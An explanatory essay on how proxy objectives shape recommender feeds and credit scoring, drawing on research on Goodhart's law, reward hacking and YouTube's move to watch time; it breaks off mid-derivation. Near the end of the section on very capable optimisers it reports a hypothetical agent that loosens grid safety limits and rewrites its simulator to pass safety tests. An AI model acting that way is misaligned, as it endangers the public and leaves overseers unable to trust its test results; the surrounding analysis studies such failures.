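# How the Choice of Objective Shapes Recommender and Lending Systems

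## How a goal is turned into something a system can optimise

A recommender system chooses which items, such as social media posts or videos, to show a person and in what order. A credit scoring system estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay, and a lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend. Companies now build most of these systems with machine learning, which fits a statistical model to records of past behaviour instead of relying on hand-written rules.

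A recommender or lending model needs an objective function, a quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. This quantity has to be computable from data, but what a company wants usually can't be computed that way. For example, its data doesn't record whether an evening on a social network was time well spent, or whether a loan left a family better off. The company therefore optimises something it can count, such as comments or repayments. That quantity is called a proxy, and what the company originally wanted is its intended goal.

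### Choosing what to predict

Settling on a proxy can take months of argument. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes one such argument at a subsidiary of a large American e-commerce company. One of the two researchers worked for the company as a data scientist for six months in 2017. The subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected details from people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold those details ("leads") to car dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

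Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead for a dealer was one that dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too little training data. They used credit scores instead, which the company had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that approval became much more likely above a score of 500, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

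By then a score range stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether anyone would finance the lead, which stood in for the lead's quality. Each substitution was sensible given the available data, and nobody chose credit scores as a goal in themselves. The models did barely better than chance near the cut-off, partly because one of the score ranges ran from 476 to 525, and the company halted the project about two months later. This is only one project, and Passi and Barocas chose it because the negotiation was easy to see there, but they report similar dynamics in other projects at the same firm.

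A model's target label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. Choosing a label also means choosing a time window and a population. In *New Definition of Higher-Risk Consumer Loans and Securities* (2015), the American credit-score company VantageScore took loans that were active at the start of a two-year period and counted those that fell at least 90 days behind, were written off or entered bankruptcy before the period ended. This definition treats a borrower who is always 80 days late, or who first falls 90 days behind in month 25, the same as one who always pays on time.

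Past decisions also shape the population in the data. Lieli and White, in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, point out that a lender can observe repayment only for people whom some lender has already accepted. Similarly, a platform learns how people react only to posts it has shown them. Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a partial remedy in which platforms add small amounts of random noise to the ranking or test different rankings on different users. A lender could approve a few applicants at random for the same reason, but it would lose money on bad loans.

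### Ranking a feed

Meta describes the process behind Facebook's Feed in four steps. The system first gathers the posts a viewer could see. It then collects thousands of signals about each post, such as who posted it and how often the viewer has interacted with that person. More than 100 models use these signals to predict what the viewer would do, such as comment on the post or hide it. Finally, the system combines the predictions into one number per post and sorts the posts by that number.

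That number is the ranking score. In the simplified form that Eckles gives, it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + … + (weight of a hide × probability of a hide)

Actions that suggest displeasure, such as hiding a post, usually get negative weights. X has published code for its For You feed that combines predicted engagement (recorded behaviour such as likes, replies and shares) in the same way.

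The order of a feed depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 1 point and a hide is worth −20, and the feed has two posts to rank, a friend's holiday photo and a neighbour's complaint about parking.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Probability of a hide | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
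| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

With comments at 5 points, the photo ranks first. Above 5.5 points the complaint does, and at 10 it leads by a wide margin, even though the viewer is ten times as likely to hide it. Because the predictions are the same in both columns, a better prediction model would not settle which order is right, and someone has to decide how many points a comment should get.

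According to Eckles, managers sometimes set the weights by judgement alone, but they often run A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of the ranking. They compare the versions on per-user measures, such as the share of days on which people log in, their answers to surveys, or advertising revenue. A company might maximise one of these measures without letting another fall. 100 posts can be arranged in more than 10^156 orders, too many to search for the one that does best on such a measure, so scoring the posts one at a time is used as a shortcut.

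A feed therefore has at least two layers of objective. The models are trained to predict single actions accurately, while the people who choose the weights aim at something broader. Eckles told the senators that established platforms typically do not just maximise short-run engagement, and Meta says that it uses surveys and that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value. These statements are a good reason not to assume that a feed maximises only clicks, but they don't establish that the broader measures are good.

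### Approving a loan

A loan decision has fewer parts. Say the lender gains G if the borrower repays and loses L if the borrower defaults, meaning that the borrower fails to repay as the lender defines it. A model estimates the probability of repayment, p. The expected profit from lending is then

p × G − (1 − p) × L

and a lender who cares only about profit should approve when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (G + L) > L, so the rule is to approve when

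p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. Lieli and White derive the same rule, measuring G and L relative to what the lender would earn from a government bond.

Take a loan of £1,000 on which the lender makes £150 if all goes well and loses £600 if it doesn't. The threshold is 600 / 750, or 0.80. An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying brings an expected profit of £37.50, and one with a 75% chance brings an expected loss of the same amount. Now let the lender charge much more interest, so that G rises to £400. The threshold drops to 600 / 1,000, or 0.60. An applicant with a 65% chance of repaying is now worth £50 to the lender, although about one in three such borrowers will default. (This assumes that the higher price doesn't itself cause more defaults, which is generous.)

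Because G and L vary with a loan's terms, one threshold can't be right for every loan. Lieli and White complain that lenders customarily use a uniform cut-off anyway, often from a rule of thumb. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, describes each bank as setting cut-offs to suit its appetite for risk.

Lieli and White also point out that a predictive model can be accurate on average and still go wrong near the threshold for approving a loan, the only place where a small error changes a decision. Using records of 1,000 customers of a German bank, they fitted a model directly to the lender's profit and found that it could produce more profitable decisions than a standard regression.

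The same arithmetic can include aims other than profit. If the lender in the first example values each loan to a particular group at an extra £50, whether or not the loan goes bad, G becomes £200, L becomes £550 and the threshold for that group falls from 0.80 to about 0.73. Lieli and White suggest using such a premium to reduce the unintended exclusion of minority applicants.

### One decision or many

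Both examples treat each decision as if nothing later depended on it. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. In this branch of machine learning a system takes a series of actions and receives a numerical reward after each, and the objective is the expected total over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on.

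Suppose the reward is minutes of use per day. An aggressive feed gets 10 minutes on the first day and 5 on each of the next two, as people tire of it, while a calmer feed gets 8 every day. The aggressive feed scores higher on the first day, but over three days, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, it totals about 18.6 against 21.7 for the calmer one. A longer horizon can therefore remove one sort of short-sightedness, but it doesn't change what the reward measures. A feed that gave people a habit they regretted would still be rewarded for the minutes they spent on it every day.

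Many real systems fall between the two. A platform's models make one-step predictions, while its managers choose weights by watching what happens to users over weeks.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that everything people mean by goals can be expressed as a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when that is true. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy five conditions. One is that the designer must have a view on any two outcomes, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. This is hard for one designer, and harder for a company whose departments want different things.

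### Whose intent

The parties behind a system can want different things, though discussions of what its designers intended tend to assume a single intention. At CarCorp, the dealers wanted sales, while CarCorp wanted the dealers to renew. None of the definitions of quality that Passi and Barocas record concerned whether the loan would suit the applicant.

What a feed's users seem to want, judging by their behaviour, can also differ from what they say they want when asked. Economists call the first a revealed preference and the second a stated preference, and engagement data contain only the first. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so models learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between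 Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suspected that platforms maximise engagement for revenue, and one doubted that serving users' values would be profitable.

In lending, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) separates the firm's interests from the customer's by calling credit risk a "lender-focused" test and affordability a "borrower-focused" one. A loan is affordable if the borrower can repay it without hardship. Someone who keeps up the payments by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere therefore counts as a success in the repayment data even though the loan is unaffordable. The FCA's *Creditworthiness assessment* (2018) requires a firm to have proper regard to affordability before it lends, a rule that would probably be unnecessary if the profit-maximising threshold already ensured affordability.

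These systems also affect the public, including people who never open the app or apply for the loan, by influencing politics or house prices.

### Two ways to fail

A proxy can miss the firm's own goal even when there is no conflict between the firm and its users. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of content types that draw feedback at different rates. If people comment on videos more readily than on articles they value just as much, a ranking built on comments will favour videos, even though nobody wanted that. A news publisher with a public mission has a similar problem when its recommender raises readership but makes the reporting central to that mission harder to find. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) proposes a method for such publishers to steer recommendations towards editorial aims.

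The way proxies go wrong under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, later republished as a chapter in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

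Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the slogan, and feeds and loans offer easy illustrations of each:

- Regressional: a proxy is the goal plus noise, so the posts with the highest scores are partly the ones whose scores came out too high by luck.
- Extremal: the link between proxy and goal held in the ordinary range and breaks outside it, as when a model fitted to cautious lending meets a boom.
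- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. A platform that nags people to comment gets more comments, and each one then reveals less about interest.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the measure. Posters write bait for replies, and loan applicants learn which answers raise a score.

These mechanisms differ greatly in how harmful they are. The regressional one is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but in its simplest form, selecting on the proxy still helps, though the actual gain is smaller than the measured one. The others can make further optimisation useless or harmful.

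A proxy can serve its operator well and still harm others, a case Goodhart's law does not cover. Repayment may track a lender's profit perfectly while borrowers go without necessities to keep up their payments. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call the match between a system and its operator's goals direct alignment, and the match with the goals of everyone affected social alignment. Better engineering helps with direct alignment but can make social alignment worse, since a lender that can better predict which borrowers it can exploit will exploit more of them. Firms have little reason of their own to fix a failure that is profitable, which is why Korinek and Balwit look to norms and regulation to improve social alignment.

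In practice, it is hard to tell a developer who overlooked a harm from one who accepts it. Korinek and Balwit illustrate both cases with the same invented recommender. A developer called Mark builds it to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed, having set too narrow a goal. In the other, he finds out and does not change course. The code and the harm could be the same in both versions, and only Mark's wishes differ. Outsiders have to infer a real company's wishes from internal documents and from what it did to the weights once it knew about the harm.

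## What happens in theory when a proxy is optimised

Optimising a proxy can lead to bad results even when the designer means well and controls the whole system. Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically when this happens. Their models are far simpler than a real feed or lender, so it matters which of their assumptions hold in practice.

### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can put only some of them into the objective. More of each attribute is always better, but they compete for limited resources, so eventually a system can raise one only by lowering another. In their main example, a platform's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four depend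 on limited user attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer optimises revenue and engagement quality and leaves out diversity and well-being. The designer's total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls steeply. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

A smaller invented example shows why. Let x be engagement and y be users' well-being, with zero marking a barely acceptable level of each. Suppose x and y can't add up to more than 4, and the designer's utility is

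U = 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

With this formula, an extra unit of either attribute matters a lot when that attribute is scarce and hardly at all when it is plentiful. The system's objective is to maximise x.

| Engagement (x) | Well-being (y) | Designer's utility (U) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 6 | −2 | 6.0 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.0 |

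At first, the engagement gained is worth more than the well-being lost, because well-being is plentiful and engagement is scarce. At x = 2, a little more engagement is worth exactly as much as the well-being lost to gain it. The system keeps increasing engagement past this point because y isn't in its objective, and each further unit of well-being lost does twice as much harm as the one before.

The general theorem needs two conditions. The first is that, for any given level of utility, changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level, typically because of diminishing returns, as in the example. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes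 utility below any given level, whatever algorithm is used. The second condition matters a great deal because, if y could not fall below 0 in the example, optimisation would end at a utility of 8.9, leaving the designer better off than at the start.

Feeds clearly have limited resources and incomplete objectives, but it is less clear how far the attributes left out of the objective can fall. Users who become miserable enough leave, which lowers engagement, so an objective that measures engagement over a long period reflects some of the harm to users. It reflects much less of the harm to people who never use the platform.

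In lending, the shared resource is the borrower's income, since a pound spent on repayments can't be spent on food. Bankruptcy law and price caps limit the harm to borrowers. A loan can also create resources, for example by paying for a car that gets the borrower to a better job, and then lender and borrower can both gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but in the example above there would be no gains, because engagement can rise only if well-being falls. The system would also have to hold constant many things that nobody has written down.

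The other remedy is for the designer to keep replacing the objective. In the worst case this fails too, since a system might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before anyone could react. The guarantee therefore requires an efficient system, which gives up an omitted attribute only to get more of a listed one. At each step the designer lists the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource and lets the system run briefly. In the example this means pursuing engagement until x reaches 2 and then stopping. Utility is sure to rise as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast the designer reacts. Combining the two remedies, by trading off only the most and least valuable attributes at each step and freezing the others, leads to the best possible state.

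A platform that keeps revising its weights is applying something like the second remedy. But to do this properly, it needs some measure of well-being so it can tell when well-being has become scarcer than engagement.

### How closely a proxy has to match

Perhaps a designer could find a proxy that is incomplete but still safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended goal. Let π and π′ be two policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and let J₁ and J₂ be the expected total reward under the goal and under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

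J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π′ to π improves the proxy and worsens the goal. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. Ties are allowed.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. Getting the values slightly wrong can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding them equally never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal rewards do reverse them, because the proxy ranks a clean attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above a clean kitchen.

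These safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. If the proxy omits the kitchen, always cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on the goal and 0 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose from all randomised policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the goal does or score them all equally. The argument is easiest to see for a system that can pick one policy at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose the goal and the proxy are each scaled from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. By mixing the best and worst policies, the system can reach any matching pair of scores, such as 0.4 on both scales. If another policy scores 0.3 on the goal and 0.5 on the proxy, switching to it from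 the 0.4 mixture raises the proxy and lowers the goal. An unhackable proxy must therefore give every policy the same score as the goal does, which makes it the goal in different units.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that differs from the goal.

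Skalse and colleagues concede that this standard is "arguably too strict". A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, although no dishwashing robot would ever find that policy. Hackable proxies also don't always get hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

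*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, which it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues. This definition applies to proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse result than the reference policy.

The looser definition is more useful for feeds. The set of possible rankings is enormous and platforms do randomise, so practically every ranking score is hackable in the strict sense, and knowing this is of little help in judging a particular change. An A/B test is closer to the looser definition because it compares a new ranking with the current one and can show whether the new one does worse, provided that the platform measures what it cares about.

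A lender choosing among ten approval thresholds has a finite list of policies, so safe proxies for borrowers' welfare exist, but profit may not be one of them. If a threshold of 0.60 earns more than one of 0.80 but leaves borrowers worse off, profit is a hackable proxy for their welfare.

### Treating the objective as evidence

If designers can't write a perfect objective, they could build a system that doesn't take its objective literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that the designer chose the function because it produced good behaviour in the setting where they tried it, so the function is informative about that setting but may be meaningless elsewhere.

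Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. The designer writes weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true weights are w is

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count that the robot gets in M by following the written reward, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true goal. β is larger when the designer is better at writing rewards, and P(w) is the probability of w before seeing any evidence. Z(w) adds up the same exponential term over all the rewards the designer might have written, which corrects for goals under which every behaviour scores highly.

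"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain grass and dirt, and she doesn't consider the possibility of lava. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two goals, one with no penalty for crossing lava and one with a 10-point penalty. Since the training maps have no lava, the lava entry in φ̃, the expected feature counts in training, is zero. Both goals therefore fit the evidence equally well, and their probabilities stay at one half. The robot then plans for the worst of the goals that remain plausible. If crossing lava saves 4 points of travel, the worst case is a net loss of 6, so the robot goes round.

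Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. Their robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took Alice's reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings on lava, it headed for the target on which both agreed.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still worked well when the reward was computed from the raw measurements. When the reward depended on a terrain classifier, every method did much worse. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer from terrain that the classifier had already labelled, so it had more trouble working out what to be unsure about.

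A feed's ranking score is also a weighted sum, and the platform knows what content it had when it tuned the weights, so it could distrust them when a new format appears. Likewise, once a recession begins, a lender could distrust a score built while incomes were rising.

However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest having it ask the designer instead. A lender that followed the same rule would turn away people with unusual credit histories, many of whom would repay. The method also assumes that designers' mistakes aren't systematic. Most importantly, it infers what the designer intended, so if a firm intended to maximise revenue, inferring that goal more accurately doesn't help its users.

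### What a click leaves out

A click shows that someone chose an item but not how much it was worth to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models what a platform loses by optimising such a signal.

Their platform shows a user two items per visit, and the user picks the better one or neither. Everyone likes popular items moderately. A few fans value niche items very highly, while everyone else mildly dislikes them, so that on average a niche item is worth no more than choosing nothing. Tastes also vary randomly from visit to visit. If the two items have underlying values a and b, then

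probability of engaging = (e^a + e^b) / (1 + e^a + e^b)

expected utility = ln(1 + e^a + e^b)

Suppose popular items are worth 1 to everyone. One user in 100 is a fan who values niche items at 99, and the other 99 users value them at −1. A user shown two popular items engages 84.5% of the time. Replacing one of those items with a niche item lowers this to 75.5% for ordinary users and raises it to nearly 100% for the fan. Average engagement therefore drops by almost 9 percentage points. Average utility rises by about 28% because the fan gains so much, but the fan's click adds no more to measured engagement than anyone else's.

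Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, even if it cares about the distant future. They compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each type and drops the niche items once a user's choices suggest that the user isn't a fan. Exploring this way loses little engagement, since about 91% of ordinary users pass over the niche item on the first visit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the exploring policy gives up 0.12% of engagement and delivers 53.4% more utility, without measuring utility. A platform that cares only about the current visit would lose 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility.

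The pattern also appeared in simulations where the platform didn't know the distribution of tastes in advance, as long as few enough users liked the niche items. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that fans value niche items more when there are fewer of them, which keeps the fans' total benefit large. If the one fan in 100 valued niche items at 5 instead of 99, the long-run gain would be under 2%.

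Some field evidence suggests that ranking only by popularity loses value. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more welfare than a uniform bestseller list, though the gains were uneven.

Feeds fit this model fairly well, and they show far more than two items, which should reduce the loss from exploring even further. Repayment data have the same defect as clicks, since a loan that rescued a business and one that paid for a forgettable holiday look identical once repaid. But the remedy doesn't carry over to lending, because a platform can put a risky item next to a safe one and lose almost nothing, whereas a lender that experiments on an applicant risks the whole loan.

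### People who regret what they choose

Watch time captures more of a fan's enthusiasm than a click does only if people spend time on what they value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption. They compare a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

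In their model a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the thoughtful side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful side.
- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful side still wants more.
- m is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive side into another one. They call this moreishness.

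A visit has two phases. The user first consumes the items they wanted, 1/(1 − q) on average, and gains v − W from each. Temptation may then keep them there for another m/(1 − m) items, each of which costs them W. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the net value would be negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising moreishness has these effects:

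| Moreishness (m) | Items consumed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness (how strongly it tempts the user to keep going), the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero net value.

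Session length alone isn't enough to detect the problem. Starting from the first row, raising q to 0.75 would lengthen sessions to 4 items and double the net value to 8. Raising m to two-thirds instead would also lengthen sessions to 4 items, but it would halve the net value to 2.

Maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Some extra moreishness can even help if the more moreish content is also better. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must be either more moreish than the best content or both longer-lasting and less valuable, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

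Even a small survey can help tell these cases apart. A platform can check whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, or ask people how long they meant to stay. At m = 0.8, users meant to consume 2 items but consumed 6.

Users can try to correct the platform themselves, but this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that autoplays whatever keeps people listening. To steer the service towards calm music, the user has to start more gripping music less often than they otherwise would.

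Autoplay and endless scrolling make real feeds resemble this model, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* suggests that quick reactions dominate behavioural data most where there is a lot of it. However, the model's users are unusually good at predicting how a visit will go. If real users underestimate how long they will stay, they will keep coming back after the visits have stopped being worthwhile, and the platform won't get the warning of a sudden exit. Platforms that survey their users, as YouTube and Facebook eventually did, have evidence beyond session length.

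A lender that takes repeat borrowing as a sign of satisfaction makes the same inference as the host with the crisps, although the model wasn't built for loans. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy, so none of these results requires greed.

### When the optimiser is very capable

The harms so far are limited by what the system can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when the system is extremely capable. In their model, the designer fixes in advance an objective that scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score.

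They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. One is the best average result from a policy chosen in complete ignorance. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and does neither good nor harm. The other is the best average result when a capable agent maximises an objective written in complete ignorance. This can be much worse, because the agent would competently rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V set between the two benchmarks.

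The theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's true preferences that an objective must contain to keep the expected result at V or above:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face; a is the largest of these chances. D is a measure of distance,

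D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

where ε is the result of the arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. The reason for the product is that the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will turn out to be possible. The objective has to identify a good outcome for each of roughly 1/a contingencies, and D is the information needed for each one.

Whether this is a lot depends on the numbers. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could be far larger for software that runs a power grid. An outcome there is the whole future record of the system, and specifying one might take terabytes, multiplied by millions or billions of contingencies. The theorem is alarming only if good outcomes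 are that rare, which it doesn't establish.

It also relies on strong independence assumptions. What the designer wants must be unrelated to what is attainable, and learning that one outcome is bad must give the designer no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax the second assumption by allowing groups of outcomes to share a value, and argue that the requirement can still be very large. But their designer still learns nothing about one group from another, whereas people and trained models generalise much more broadly.

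Another result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some proxy beats the harmless benchmark if the system optimises it only gently, however little information the designer can convey. In practice this means stopping training early or keeping the system close to its default behaviour. They also recommend updating the objective as the system runs.

Today's feeds and lending systems are far from meeting these conditions. They choose from a few actions, such as reordering posts or setting an interest rate, and managers can change the objective when something goes wrong. The theorem would be more relevant to a capable agent told to maximise a company's revenue for the next year by any means it could find. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety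 limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that it still passes the tests.

### Writing the intention down

Several of these remedies depend on someone knowing what an objective was for and when to revise it. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose recording this in a document that designers keep updating after release. They intend it for any system repeatedly retrained on data from its own use, including recommenders.

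A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. In the intent section, designers state the goal in words and explain why they chose the measures in the objective. They also list any measures they monitor but deliberately leave out of the objective, and any known ways of gaming it. In the maintenance section, they state how often they will revisit the report and which events will force an earlier review, and they log every change and the reason for it.

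A lender's report might state that its model maximises expected profit, that staff monitor complaints of hardship but don't train the model on them, and that a specified rise in complaints triggers a review. It would also have to explain how a rejected applicant can contest the decision.

Gilbert and colleagues consulted the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, and wrote a report on it. The report's questions included which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its release. Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report on MovieLens, a film recommender.

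The main value of a Reward Report may be its dated log. If a firm has said in advance which harm it will watch for, outsiders can check what it did when that harm increased, and can more easily tell whether the firm overlooked the harm or accepted it. However, the report can't stop a firm from choosing a bad proxy, and a firm could write down a more flattering goal than the one it pursues.

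## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube has judged its recommendations first by views, then by the time people spent watching, and then by how satisfied people said they were. The company introduced each new measure to fix a fault in the previous one, and its engineers have published enough about their models to show how the changes worked.

### From views to watch time

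In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity. According to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), someone who mostly watched cooking videos might find only sports and music on the homepage. By 2010 the site was suggesting videos watched by people with similar habits, but it still favoured videos with many views. A magazine history republished by VideoNuze describes the result as winner-take-all, with lesser-known uploads seldom getting a chance.

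Counting views also rewarded anything that made people click. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube admitted that its suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching, and mentioned cleavage in thumbnails as an example. The 2021 account describes a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one promising title after another, but keeps finding someone in a bedroom talking about the match. Each click counted as a view, so a fan who never found the highlights could produce more views than one who found them at once.

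In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including on whatever they watched next. The effects were immediate: views fell by 20%, according to the 2021 account, and total watch time rose, according to the 2012 post. Both changes fit the company's explanation that many of the lost views had been worthless. But they would also fit a shift towards longer videos, because people can watch fewer of those in an evening. The changes therefore don't prove that viewers were better off.

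YouTube argued in 2012 that people who watched more were happier with what they found. It had commercial reasons too. More watching meant more revenue for video makers, and the company wanted to compete for the several hours a day households spent watching television.

Video makers adapted quickly. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that either tactic might backfire, because the company was optimising for a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

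### How a click model can predict watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picks out candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network predicts the expected watch time per impression. An impression is counted each time YouTube shows someone a video they could click.

The engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. They weighted each clicked impression by the time the person then spent watching, and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1. It isn't immediately obvious why this works, and *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* offers an explanation.

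Take N similar impressions, of which k led to clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Training looks for the value of p, normally the probability of a click, that maximises

(T₁ + … + Tₖ) log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Now let E be the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and let c be the share of impressions that people click. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives

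p / (1 − p) = E / (1 − c)

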